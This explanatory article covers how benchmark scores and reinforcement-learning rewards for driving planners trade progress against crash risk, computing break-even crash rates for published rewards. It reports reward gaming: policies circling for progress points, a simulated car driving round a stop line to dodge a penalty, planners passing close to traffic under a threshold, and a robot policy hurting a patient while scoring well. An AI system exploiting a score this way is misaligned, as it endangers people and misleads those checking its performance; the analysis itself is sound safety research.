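# Progress rewards and risk in driving planners: how the scoring metric favours risky trajectories

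## How a planner chooses a trajectory, and what its score contains

The motion planner in an automated driving system decides where the car should be over the next few seconds. It works from what cameras and, on many cars, laser scanners detect around the car, and a controller then operates the steering, throttle and brakes. The planner's output is a trajectory, which is a path with timing, typically a short list of positions and headings covering about four seconds. Many current planners generate several candidate trajectories, score each one with a rule or learned model called the scorer, and follow the one with the highest score. Most scores reward distance covered and penalize collisions, rule violations and rough driving, so the balance among those parts affects how much risk the car will take to make progress.

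A car is about to make an unprotected left turn at an intersection in a country that drives on the right. It has a green light but no green arrow, and an oncoming car with the right of way is some distance away. The planner has three candidate trajectories: wait until the oncoming car has passed, cross in front of it, or creep forward a metre or two. Creeping shortens the eventual turn and improves the view, but it puts the nose of the car nearer the oncoming lane. The planner cannot predict with certainty whether the oncoming driver will hold speed, slow down or accelerate.

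### The planning loop

*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) describes a rule-based planner called PDM-Closed. The planner runs in nuPlan, a simulator and benchmark that Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues built from 1,282 hours of recorded driving in four cities (*Towards learning-based planning*, 2024). It reads the position, speed and heading of nearby road users and a detailed map, and finds the centre line of the lanes that lead to its destination. It forecasts the movements of other road users by assuming that each keeps its present speed and direction. It then proposes fifteen trajectories by combining five target speeds, from 20 to 100 per cent of the speed limit, with three lateral positions (on the centre line and a metre to either side). In the left-turn scene, the slowest proposals would be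 close to a creep, and the fastest would go early.

PDM-Closed simulates each proposal for four seconds in steps of a tenth of a second. Because a car does not follow a drawn line exactly, the simulation uses a controller to steer a simplified model of the car. The planner scores the simulated motion and picks the proposal with the highest score, but a separate rule makes it brake hard if even that proposal leads to an expected collision within two seconds. The car carries out only the first moment of the plan before the planner repeats the process, ten times a second in nuPlan's standard setting. Replanning makes many choices easy to revise, such as creeping forward, but once a car is halfway across the oncoming lane, stopping may be worse than carrying on.

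Dauner and colleagues settled on several proposals because a single target speed gave aggressive driving in some scenarios and too little progress in others. Their planner, PDM-Closed, scored 92 to 93 out of 100 in simulated driving, compared with 76 to 77 for the single-speed planner it extends. With this change, the score determines how boldly the planner drives, instead of a hand-set speed.

Learned planners follow the same pattern, using neural networks to generate the candidates, score them, or both. Their candidate pools contain many bad options, so the quality of the chosen trajectory depends heavily on the scorer. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined two generators in *Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring*. DiffusionDrive proposes twenty candidates per scene, and MeanFuser proposes eight. On the training scenes of the NAVSIM benchmark, 16.6 per cent of DiffusionDrive's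 candidates and 8.4 per cent of MeanFuser's failed the collision check.

### What goes into the number

*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) sorts the reward terms that driving researchers use into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules, and finds no standard definition of safety, progress or comfort. In practice, benchmarks supply these definitions. *NAVSIM* (2024), which introduced the benchmark of the same name, defines five components, each between 0 and 1, and combines them into the Predictive Driver Model Score (PDMS).

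| Component | How NAVSIM computes it | In the left turn |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | 0 for an at-fault collision with a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist; 0.5 for hitting a static object | Going early runs the risk |
| Drivable area | 0 if the car leaves the road surface, otherwise 1 | All three candidates should pass |
| Ego progress | Distance along the route, divided by an estimate of what PDM-Closed could safely cover, capped at 1 | Waiting loses credit, unless PDM-Closed would also have waited |
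| Time to collision (TTC) | 0 if at any moment the car, keeping its speed and heading, would hit another vehicle within a set time; otherwise 1 | Going early can fail without any crash |
| Comfort | 1 if acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) stay within limits | A hurried start could fail |

nuPlan's closed-loop score also covers the speed limit and driving on the wrong side of the road, and a later version of NAVSIM's score, the extended PDMS or EPDMS, adds traffic lights, driving direction and lane keeping.

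A score's components can be gates or weighted terms. A gate multiplies the whole score, so a candidate that fails it drops to zero or loses a large share. Weighted terms are added together, so a gain on one can make up for a loss on another. In NAVSIM, collision and drivable area are gates, while progress, time to collision and comfort are weighted terms. An early turn that passes uncomfortably close to the oncoming car can therefore regain through progress some of what it loses on time to collision. The usual metric in the CARLA simulator is the driving score. *DriveDPO* (2025) describes it, for a set of CARLA test routes named Bench2Drive, as combining the share of the route completed with penalties for violations.

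The score must include progress because a parked car would otherwise score perfectly. It hits nobody, stays on the road and jolts no passenger, and NAVSIM does not count a collision against a car that was standing still. Waymo researchers Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, penalised their simulated car only for coming within a metre of another vehicle or the road edge. Under that reward alone, a car that stops in its lane with a metre to spare on every side gets the best possible total, zero. Lu and colleagues relied on imitation of human drivers to make the car move, and warned that planners trained on rewards alone may struggle to make progress where they must coordinate with other traffic. nuPlan penalises a parked car through both a weighted progress term and a gate that sets the score to zero when the car makes too little progress.

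Rewarding a planner for moving also rewards it for exposing the car to risk. Abouelazm and colleagues point out that risk rises as soon as a car starts moving, yet the reward has to encourage it to move.

### Selection, reward and labels

PDM-Closed uses its score while driving to choose among candidate trajectories. To check each candidate, it needs a forecast of what other road users will do and a good enough map. The planner doesn't change between drives, so if the early turn scores highest, the car will make that turn every time it encounters the same scene.

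In reinforcement learning, the score is a reward that training uses to change the planner itself. The planner, or policy, tries actions in a simulator and receives a reward after each. Training adjusts it to increase the total reward, usually giving later rewards less weight. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) surveyed around 100 papers that use CARLA and found that more than 80 per cent rely on model-free methods, which learn from trial and error without building a model of how traffic behaves. One common family of methods pairs the policy with a second network, the critic, that estimates how much reward the present situation should bring. When an action brings more than the estimate, training makes that action more likely. Suppose the early turn succeeds nine times in ten and each success beats the critic's estimate.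 Early turns will become more common unless the penalty for the crash on the tenth attempt outweighs the gains from the other nine. *Intend, Reflect, Refine* (2026) uses PDMS as one of the four parts of its reward, so it trains the planner directly on the benchmark's trade-off between progress and safety.

A score can also supply training labels for a learned scorer. A recorded scene includes what every other car did next, so the simulator can compute each component for any candidate. A car on the road has no such record, so Li and colleagues trained nine small networks, one for each component of EPDMS, to predict the simulator's labels from the planner's sensor data. During driving, the benchmark's own formula combines the nine predictions into a score for each candidate, and the car follows the candidate with the highest score. The winner of the 2024 NAVSIM competition, which drew 463 entries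 from 143 teams, also learned to predict component scores, and combined them with a measure of how closely each candidate resembled human driving.

Li and colleagues note that because most components are pass or fail, two trajectories a few centimetres apart can receive opposite labels, and the scorer has to distinguish them using nearly identical inputs. For example, one early turn might clear the oncoming vehicle's bumper while another clips it.

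### Copying human drivers instead

Imitation learning uses no score. It trains the planner to reproduce what human drivers did in recorded scenes, so if they mostly waited at left turns like this one, the planner will mostly wait too. It picks up the drivers' balance between getting through and staying safe without anyone having to specify it. Lu and colleagues argue that such a planner has no explicit knowledge of good driving and can respond unpredictably in rare situations that the recordings barely cover. Their combination of imitation with the safety-only reward cut failures, meaning collisions and departures from the road, by more than 38 per cent compared with imitation alone in the hardest scenarios. This is good evidence for rewards that penalise danger, but it provides little evidence about rewarding distance, because their reward had no progress term.

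Driving like a human also does not maximise the score. On NAVSIM's test scenes, the recorded human drivers score 100 per cent on avoiding collisions, staying in the drivable area and time to collision, and 99.9 on comfort, but only 87.5 on progress. The near-perfect figures are partly due to scene selection, because the benchmark's designers removed scenes in which the human scored below 0.8 overall. Still, a planner that matched those drivers could substantially raise its score only by making more progress.

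### Testing one plan, or letting the planner drive

Open-loop evaluation scores a single plan from a recorded scene. In closed-loop evaluation, the simulator moves the car, and the planner has to make its next plan from wherever the car ended up, even if its own mistakes put it there. The two methods can give very different results. nuPlan's traditional open-loop score measures how close a plan comes to the human's trajectory. Dauner and colleagues found that a simple learned planner scored 86 on it but only 50 to 54 in closed loop, while an older rule-based planner scored 38 in open loop and 76 to 77 in closed loop.

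NAVSIM falls between these. It takes one plan, holds it fixed for four seconds, simulates the car following it, and scores the outcome on collisions, progress and other criteria. *S2Planner* (2026) notes that PDMS evaluates a proposed trajectory against a fixed future, not long-horizon driving among agents that respond. In the NAVSIM paper's comparison of 37 rule-based and 114 learned planners, PDMS tracked closed-loop results better than the distance-based score did, though the paper warns that a high PDMS does not always mean good closed-loop driving.

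The fixed future comes from non-reactive traffic, in which simulated road users replay their recorded motion whatever the planner's car does. In the left-turn scene, a replayed oncoming car won't brake for a car that cuts across it, so an early turn that a real driver would have given way to ends in a simulated crash. nuPlan also offers reactive traffic, in which other cars adjust their speed by a car-following rule. Dauner and colleagues judged the replayed traffic excessively aggressive and the reactive traffic unrealistically passive. Replayed traffic could therefore make an early turn that depends on the other driver giving way look worse than it is, and reactive traffic could make it look better than it is.

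### When the risky turn scores higher

Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *When the Score Becomes the Target*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) apply this to driving benchmarks, whose scores are now used as rewards and selection rules as well as to evaluate planners. They define metric validity as the property that gains in a score still reflect gains in the driving it is meant to measure. They argue that showing this for the trajectories a planner produced before optimisation does not establish it for those produced afterwards. Where validity fails, the result is metric exploitation, in which the score rises through behaviour that leaves the driving no better or makes it worse. For example, a planner might learn to pass close to oncoming cars while staying just outside the time-to-collision threshold.

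The scoring formula can favour a risky turn even without a loophole. Suppose, with invented numbers, that waiting scores 0.8, a clean early turn scores 1, and a crash scores 0. If the probability of a crash is *p*, the early turn scores 1 − *p* on average, which beats waiting whenever *p* is below 0.2. This threshold is the break-even risk, the added probability of failure at which the extra progress leaves the expected score unchanged. Here it equals one crash in five turns, which is far too high a risk for a few metres of progress.

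PDM-Closed forecasts a single position for the oncoming car at each moment and does not compute *p*. If that forecast leaves a gap, the early turn passes the collision gate with no penalty and is compared with the other candidates on progress. A learned scorer produces something like a probability, so a predicted 0.9 on the collision component reduces the candidate's score by a tenth, and a large enough lead in progress can make up the difference.

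Li and colleagues' results show a small trade of this sort. When they added a plain learned scorer to MeanFuser, progress on the NAVSIM test scenes rose from 82.8 to 84.8, but the share of plans that passed the time-to-collision check fell from 95.0 to 93.8 per cent, and the collision component fell from 98.6 to 98.2. PDMS rose from 89.0 to 89.7 even though the planner came closer to other cars more often. The shifts are small, and the scorer did not simply exchange safety for speed, since drivable-area compliance also improved by a point.

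## The price of a collision in a summed reward

The reward in reinforcement learning is usually a sum of progress points and penalties, with no gate, so enough progress can outweigh a crash. The sizes of the progress reward and the collision penalty therefore determine the crash rate at which driving and staying put score the same, even if the designer never calculated it.

Take the left turn again. Waiting scores *B*, a clean early turn scores *S*, and a crash scores *K*. If the early turn ends in a crash with probability *p*, it is worth (1 − *p*)*S* + *pK* on average. Setting that equal to *B* gives the break-even risk:

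*p* = (*S* − *B*) / (*S* − *K*)

The top of the fraction is what a successful turn gains over waiting, and the bottom is the gap between a success and a crash. If waiting scores 0, a clean early turn 10 and a crash −90, the break-even risk is 10 per cent. A designer who wanted it at one in a million would have to set the penalty near 10 million. (NAVSIM's PDMS, with its collision gate, needs a different calculation.)

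Many rewards give *a* points for every metre driven and nothing to a parked car. A car that crashes once every *D* metres earns *aD* points between crashes and loses the penalty *C* at each one, so it scores the same as a parked car when *D* = *C*/*a*. With one point per metre and a penalty of 100, this happens when the car crashes every 100 metres.

### Crashing halfway, or staying parked

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, applied tests of this kind to published rewards. They gathered 19 papers from 2017 to 2020 that used reinforcement learning for driving, including every one they could find at the leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and chose ten for close study. Only one of the ten fully described its reward, time step, rules for ending a drive and discount (the rate at which later rewards lose value), so they got the missing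 details of the other nine by writing to their authors.

Knox and colleagues' easiest test compares a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway to its destination with one where the car stays parked. They assume that anyone with a stake would prefer the parked car. The comparison was possible for nine of the ten rewards (in the tenth paper's task a collision appeared impossible), and under seven of those nine the crash received the higher total reward.

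The reward in the 2017 paper that introduced CARLA gives one point per metre. Knox and colleagues estimate that a crash halfway along a 1 km route scores 501 and a parked car scores 0. Another reward, written in 2019 for a roundabout in CARLA, adds the car's speed in metres per second every tenth of a second and subtracts 10 for a collision. At 5 metres per second, the car regains those 10 points in about a fifth of a second.

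Two of the seven cases need qualification. One reward came from a car-racing game, and Knox and colleagues say it should not be judged by real-world safety standards. Another, from 2020, penalises the gap between the car's speed and a reference speed that the policy can raise or lower. Knox and colleagues assumed that a parked car would leave the reference at 60 km/h, which gives parking −3,711 points against 175 for the crash. If the policy lowered the reference to nearly zero, the same formula would give parking about 2,300 points, more than the crash. In the other five cases, the crash leads by 500 points or more. The estimates assume a nearly faultless drive up to the impact, which raises the crash's score, but a clumsier drive would probably not close gaps of that size.

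### The indifference point

Two rewards ranked staying parked above crashing. Knox and colleagues used a method from utility theory to measure how much risk these rewards still allowed. If crashing halfway is the worst outcome, staying parked is in the middle, and arriving is the best, then some gamble between crashing and arriving must be as good as staying parked for certain. The probability of arriving in that gamble is called the indifference point. A policy that arrives less often than this scores worse than one that stays parked.

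We can convert the probability *q* that the car arrives into a distance per crash. On average, the car completes *q*/(1 − *q*) full routes for every crash, plus half a route on the trip that ends in the crash. The distance per crash is therefore (*q*/(1 − *q*) + 0.5) times the length of the route.

One of the two rewards comes from a 2018 paper on crossing intersections, and Knox and colleagues calculated it for a left turn of about 20 metres. It gives 1 point for getting across and subtracts 10 for a collision and 0.01 for every fifth of a second that passes. A clean turn scores 0.8, a crash halfway through scores −10.1, and waiting until the 20-second limit scores −1. Attempting the turn therefore has the same expected reward as waiting when the chance of success is 83.5 per cent, which means crashing on nearly one turn in six, or once every 110 metres.

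The other reward comes from a 2019 paper on driving through crowds. It subtracts 1,000 × (*v*² + 0.5) for hitting a pedestrian or an obstacle at *v* metres per second, which is over 2,300 points even at the car's average speed of 1.35 metres per second. (The appendix prints −516 as the total for a crash, but the indifference point there matches about −2,342, the formula's result.) This reward was the strictest of the nine, and it breaks even at one crash every 1.02 km.

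Knox and colleagues compared these distances with estimates of how far American drivers travel between police-reported crashes. Drivers aged 50 to 60 go furthest, and those aged 16 and 17 go the shortest distance. For a lower bound, Knox and colleagues multiplied the 16- and 17-year-olds' risk by 37, an estimate of the effect of illegal levels of alcohol. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than that of this drunk teenager. Even under the strictest reward, a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager would score higher by driving than by parking.

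The comparison is rough, as they acknowledge. The human figures average over motorways and empty roads and leave out unreported minor bumps, whereas a 20-metre left turn or a 40-metre drive through a crowd concentrates the danger in a short distance. Correcting for that might narrow the 2,000-fold gap considerably, but one crash in six turns would still be unacceptable.

### How large the penalty would have to be

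One of the rewards that failed the crash-or-park test, published by Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde in 2020 for city driving in CARLA, failed by a wide margin. In each 0.1-second step, the car earns up to 1 point for matching a desired speed, and it loses 1 point when a collision or other failure ends the drive. A 1 km route at 30 km/h takes 120 seconds, so Knox and colleagues put a successful drive at 1,200 points. A crash halfway scores 600 − 1 = 599. A stationary car earns a quarter of a point per step because the formula gives partial credit for a speed of zero, so parking scores 25 if the simulator ends the drive after ten seconds.

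Replace the penalty of 1 with *C*, so that a crash halfway scores 600 − *C*. Parking and driving are then equal when

25 = 1,200*q* + (1 − *q*)(600 − *C*)

which rearranges to

*C* = 575 + 1,175 × *q*/(1 − *q*)

The last factor is the odds of success, meaning the number of completed drives per crash. With a penalty of 575, crashing every time is no better than parking. Each additional completed drive the designer wants per crash adds 1,175 to the penalty.

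Human crash records provide a range of possible targets. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), a paper by Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, cites one police-reported crash per 829,000 km for American drivers overall and up to one crash per 24,800 km in San Francisco. The table applies the formula to several penalties, including one for the San Francisco rate and one for a round 500,000 km.

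| Collision penalty | Break-even distance per crash, 1 km route |
|---|---|
| 1 (as published) | None: a crash halfway already outscores parking |
| 575 | 0.5 km |
| 10,000 | 8.5 km |
| 1 million | About 850 km |
| 29 million | About 24,800 km |
| 590 million | About 500,000 km |

A penalty of 590 million looks absurd next to a reward of 1 point per step because of the units. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every term in money, since governments already put prices on risk. The US Department of Transportation, for example, valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. If a kilometre of travel were worth $2 (an invented figure) to everyone it affects, one crash per 500,000 km would correspond to a cost of $1 million per crash, a figure people could debate sensibly.

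The published reward still discourages crashing, because a crash ends the drive and the car earns no more points. A car that crashes halfway along the route loses 600 points of future reward and takes a 1-point penalty. The loss is smaller in training, where the paper discounts rewards by 1 per cent for each tenth of a second of delay. With that discount, everything the car could earn after the crash is worth at most 100 points. This deterrent is the same whether the car scrapes a bumper or kills a pedestrian, and on a route that ends at a destination it shrinks to almost nothing over the last few metres.

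### Driving in circles

The calculations so far assume that the car earns progress points for getting closer to its destination, but often it earns them just for moving. Abouelazm and colleagues note that when a reward uses speed or distance travelled as a stand-in for progress, a car can earn points while driving away from its goal. Knox and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which the car circles without ever arriving and earns progress points on each lap. If a reward gives 1 point per metre and 100 for arriving, a 1 km trip earns 1,100 points, and a car circling a 50-metre loop passes that total on its 23rd lap.

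Knox and colleagues found no case so blatant in the driving papers, and suspect that designers had noticed such behaviour during testing and changed the reward. They did find a milder case in the racing-game paper, which rewarded cars for staying near the middle of the track and reported that the cars therefore missed the fastest line through bends. To check for a loophole, they suggest taking a drive that contains the bad behaviour, removing only that behaviour, and computing the total reward for both versions. The reward is flawed if the version with the bad behaviour scores higher.

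Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained a policy on a map of Tartu in Estonia, where they hope to run it on a real car. Their simulator penalises a car for touching a stop line while the light is red, but the line spans only the lane that enters the intersection. In about 16 per cent of the 110 traffic-light violations they inspected, the car had swerved into the oncoming lane and driven round the end of the line, which avoided the penalty and let it keep earning points for progress.

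Measuring progress as the reduction in the distance still to go prevents a car from gaining reward by circling, because it loses on the way out whatever it gains on the way back. Knox and colleagues consider a version that divides this reduction by the length of the route, so that a full trip adds up to 1. Under this measure, a taxi that always drops its passengers exactly halfway gets the same average progress as one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest, even though most passengers would much rather use the second taxi.

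Progress points are often a form of reward shaping, which is extra reward for behaviour that tends to lead to good results and is meant to speed up learning. Thirteen of the 19 papers clearly used some shaping. One penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving over to give a pedestrian room. Researchers know how to add shaping rewards without changing which policy is best, but none of the eight closely studied papers that used shaping discussed such a guarantee.

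### Tuning by trial and error

Knox and colleagues asked the teams behind the closely studied papers how they chose their weights. Eight answered, and all had used much the same process. They wrote down a weighted sum, trained a policy, watched it drive, adjusted the weights or terms, and repeated this until the driving looked satisfactory.

This process can set a tolerance for crashes without anyone noticing. If a car freezes at intersections during testing, the designer might halve the collision penalty. The car starts to move, and the problem seems solved. But if the reward is proportional to distance, the change also halves the distance the car must gain to offset a crash. Doubling the progress weight would have the same effect on that distance, even with the penalty unchanged. Abouelazm and colleagues make the related point that penalties set by hand are hard to interpret because their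 effect depends on the size of every other term.

A half-trained policy may drive cautiously under a reward that favours recklessness, so acceptable driving in the test runs is weak evidence that the reward is sound. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers usually train the final policy for longer than the ones they used for tuning. The longer training can bring the policy closer to what the reward favours, in situations that the designer never watched. Most of the papers with shaped rewards judged their policies by other measures, such as success rate, and didn't report the total reward. Without it, a reader can't tell whether a crash came from poor learning or from a policy that had correctly learned a bad reward.

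Language models now do some of this tuning. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a language model writes a reward as code, trains a policy on it, and revises the code after seeing the results. Most of the rewards are still weighted sums, and later revisions mainly adjust the weights. The tests use simulated robots rather than cars, but they show the same danger. One policy, trained to scratch a patient's itch, scored well on the benchmark's own reward even though it at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

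*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) offers a more systematic check than watching the policy drive. The check measures how closely a person's preferences among sets of possible outcomes match those a reward implies. This could catch a reward that makes one crash in six turns acceptable, provided the person can say reliably how much risk is too much.

### The car that refuses to move

Designers have a practical reason to keep penalties low. A policy crashes constantly at the start of training. If every crash subtracts 590 million points, driving scores far worse than staying parked, so the policy learns to stay parked and gathers no experience from which to improve. Even at the much smaller penalty of 10,000 points in the table above, a new policy that crashes once per kilometre scores higher by not moving.

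Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, and observe that such a car has learned correctly, since it can't yet drive safely. They would keep the full penalty in the definition of the task and change the training instead. One way is to start with a policy that already drives reasonably well, which could come from imitating human drivers. The other is to start with a small penalty and raise it to its full value as the driving improves. They also point out that the penalty can't stay small, because one light enough to get an inexperienced policy moving becomes too light as the policy improves.

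This answer is sound in principle, but they did not test it and list the experiment as future work. *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation* (2026) uses a similar schedule, multiplying its collision and progress terms by factors that depend on how far training has advanced. A schedule resolves the objection only if its final penalty gives an acceptable break-even distance.

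The rarity of crashes may be the harder problem. A policy that crashes once per 500,000 km on 1 km routes incurs the penalty once in 500,000 drives, so a small simulation might never produce a crash. Simulating more driving helps. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues built Gigaflow, a simulator in which one policy controls every car and learns by self-play, driving among copies of itself. A full training run covers 1.6 billion km, which would include about 3,200 crashes at that rate.

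### Rewards published in 2025 and 2026

The newest of the 19 papers is now six years old, but the same calculation applies to recent rewards. In *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) give a simulated car 1 point per metre and subtract 40 for a crash. Ignoring a small bonus for speed, a car that crashes once every 40 metres breaks even, so crashing halfway along any route longer than 80 metres scores higher than staying parked. The trained car's total approached 200 points. If most of that came from distance, its routes were well over 80 metres, and the reward fails the same test that seven of nine rewards failed in 2021.

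The reward that Sisask and colleagues use does better on that test. The car earns 0.25 points at each waypoint, with up to eight waypoints about five seconds apart. A collision subtracts up to 1 + 0.1*v* points at *v* metres per second, so at 10 metres per second it can cancel the reward from eight waypoints. A full route scores 2 points, a crash halfway scores −1, and parking scores about 0. Parking therefore scores higher than crashing, but driving has a higher expected score than parking until the risk of a crash reaches 2/(2 + 1), or two crashes in every three drives.

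Other recent rewards give a fixed number of points for arriving. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives 100 points for arriving in its intersection task and subtracts 50 for a collision. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 for arriving and subtracts 10 for hitting a vehicle or 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) follows Gigaflow's design, with 1 point for the goal and, at its test setting, a collision penalty of 3 + 0.1*v*. The table assumes that a parked car scores zero and leaves out smaller terms.

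| Reward | Success | Crash | Break-even crash risk per drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Cao and colleagues | 1 per metre | −40, plus distance covered | None on routes over 80 m |
| *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning* | 25 | −10 (vehicle), −15 (pedestrian or cyclist) | 71% (vehicle), 63% (pedestrian or cyclist) |
| *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning* | 100 | −50 | 67% |
| Sisask and colleagues | 2 | −1 after half the route, at 10 m/s | 67% |
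| *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* | 1 | −4 at 10 m/s | 20% |

Five rewards are too few to describe the field, and the omitted terms matter in some of them. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning* also penalises the car according to the square of its distance from the destination, which increases the penalty for waiting. Training can also limit crashes separately from the reward, through constrained optimisation. Still, none of these rewards, taken alone, implies a crash rate anywhere near that of human drivers. Designers have not settled on a collision weight either. *Pictura* (2026) draws each simulated driver's weight at random between 0 and 3, and *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) trains one policy with a weight of 0.5 and another with 3.

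A trained car can crash less often than a high break-even risk would allow. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* reports that the Gigaflow policy, with its settings turned towards safety, drove over 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents, further than human drivers go between police-reported crashes. Every other car on those roads was equally careful, and the simulator left out most of the difficulty of seeing the road. But the result makes sense even under a lenient reward. A policy gains no reward by crashing where a skilled driver can make good progress without added danger, and enough practice will teach it that skill.

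The size of the collision penalty matters when skill alone can't secure both progress and safety, as when an oncoming driver's intentions are unknown. The Gigaflow policy takes its reward weights as an input, so its designers can change them without retraining. When they lower its sensitivity to red lights, the same network becomes more likely to run a red light to reach its other goals.

Smaller training runs produce planners whose risk is much closer to the level their rewards allow. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) reports high accident rates when planners are rewarded for progress alone. In one traffic setting, adding risk terms to the reward cut the collision rate only from 42.5 to 35.5 per cent.

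## How the NAVSIM and nuPlan scores trade progress against safety

NAVSIM and nuPlan multiply the score by a collision term instead of subtracting a penalty. A plan that causes a serious collision scores zero however far the car travels. But when other drivers' behaviour is uncertain, a planner can still raise its expected score by accepting some risk of a zero in return for a higher score the rest of the time. Both benchmarks publish their formulas, so anyone can calculate how large that risk can be before it lowers the expected score.

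### The three formulas

*PDMS* = NC × DAC × (5 EP + 5 TTC + 2 C) / 12

*EPDMS* = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5 EP + 5 TTC + 2 LK + 2 HC + 2 EC) / 16

*nuPlan closed-loop score* = NC × DAC × DDC × MP × (5 EP + 5 TTC + 4 SC + 2 C) / 16

The terms in front of the brackets are gates: NC stands for no at-fault collision, DAC for drivable-area compliance, DDC for driving-direction compliance, TLC for traffic-light compliance and MP for making progress. Inside the brackets, EP stands for ego progress, TTC for time to collision, C for comfort, LK for lane keeping and SC for speed-limit compliance. HC and EC are newer comfort terms, history comfort and extended comfort. Each benchmark averages the result over all its scenes and usually reports it out of 100.

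The EPDMS formula comes from *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the second version of NAVSIM. The benchmark applies the formula first to a plan made from a recorded scene, then to further plans made from artificial camera views near where the first plan would have ended, and multiplies the two results.

Users of the formula differ in how they handle components that cannot be computed. Extended comfort compares consecutive plans, and in scenes where it cannot be computed, *Latent-WAM++* (2026) drops the term and rescales the other weights. The open-source driving software Autoware is stricter and gives no total unless every required component is available, according to the Autoware Foundation's *epdms metrics* documentation.

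### What counts as a failure

PDMS and nuPlan define an at-fault collision the same way, as Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues explain in *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM*. The planner's car is at fault if it hits something stationary, if its front strikes anything, or if it has a side collision while in an intersection or across more than one lane. It is not at fault when another car hits it from behind, or sideswipes it while it is in a single lane outside an intersection.

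The definition of an at-fault collision is based on geometry, not right of way. If another driver runs a red light and hits the side of the planner's car in an intersection, the planner's car counts as at fault. In the left-turn scene, the plan also scores zero if an oncoming car hits the side of the turning car. The penalty doesn't depend on speed, so scraping a car at walking pace gets the same penalty as killing a pedestrian.

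The other gates are simpler:

- **Drivable area:** zero if any corner of the car leaves the lanes, intersections and parking areas.
- **Driving direction:** in nuPlan, half after more than 2 metres in oncoming traffic, and zero after more than 6.
- **Traffic lights:** in EPDMS, zero for a violation.
- **Making progress:** in nuPlan, zero if the car covers less than 20 per cent of the distance the human driver covered.

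The time-to-collision check in nuPlan projects ahead in steps of 0.1 seconds and passes the plan if it finds no collision within 0.95 seconds. NAVSIM uses steps of 0.3 seconds and a threshold of 0.9 seconds. Both ignore some projected collisions, such as those with objects behind the car.

The comfort limits come from human driving. A car fails the lane-keeping check if it stays too far from the centre line for too long, though *DriveVLA-M0* (2026) notes that the check is off at intersections, where the centre lines may be unreliable. Progress and speed-limit compliance are the only terms inside the brackets that give partial credit.

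### Whose progress sets the standard

In nuPlan, ego progress (EP) is the distance the planner covers along the route divided by the distance the human driver covered. NAVSIM instead divides by the safe distance estimated using the PDM-Closed planner, so PDM-Closed's settings affect how much credit a plan earns for distance.

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues list those settings in full in *Supplementary Material for Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*. PDM-Closed finds its route with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard shortest-path method. Its forecast covers the nearest 50 vehicles, 25 pedestrians and 10 bicycles, and up to 50 static objects. The planner treats an intersection with a red light as a stationary obstacle. It scores its fifteen proposals using gates for collisions, drivable area and driving direction, and weights of 5 for progress, 5 for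 time to collision and 2 for comfort. Progress is a proposal's distance divided by the distance of the furthest proposal that passes every gate.

Each proposal gets its acceleration from a car-following rule, the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM):

acceleration = *a* × [1 − (*v*/*v*₀)^*δ* − (*s*\*/*s*)²]

Here *v* is the car's speed, *v*₀ its target speed, *s* the gap to the car in front and *s*\* the desired gap. When both cars travel at the same speed, *s*\* is 1 metre plus the distance covered in 1.5 seconds. The benchmark's ordinary IDM planner uses *a* = 1 m/s² and *δ* = 4. For PDM-Closed, Dauner and colleagues raised *a* to 1.5 m/s² and *δ* to 10 "to favour progress". On an open road at 90 per cent of its target speed, PDM-Closed therefore accelerates at about 0.98 m/s², compared with 0.34 m/s² for the ordinary planner.

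NAVSIM thus measures progress against a planner that drives fairly briskly, which helps explain why the recorded humans score only 87.5 on progress. That shortfall lowers their PDMS by 5.2 points, nearly all of the gap between their 94.8 and a perfect score. A fix to PDM-Closed's trajectory selection after the first NAVSIM competition changed the reference distance, and therefore how much each extra metre adds to the score.

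PDM-Closed is less reliable in unusual situations. *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (2024) tested it on rare events such as jaywalking, where it scored 42, compared with 92 on an ordinary nuPlan test set. With jaywalkers, it did worse than the plain IDM planner, and in one scene it avoided a collision by swerving round pedestrians at high speed. NAVSIM describes the reference distance it takes from PDM-Closed as an approximate safe upper bound, but these results suggest that the distance may not be safe in rare situations.

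Both benchmarks cap EP at 1. Once a plan matches the reference distance, driving further does not raise EP, and any danger it adds can only lower the expected score. This is an improvement on a score of one point per metre, which rewards speed without limit. PDM-Closed's target speeds do not exceed the speed limit, so the cap in NAVSIM usually removes the incentive to speed.

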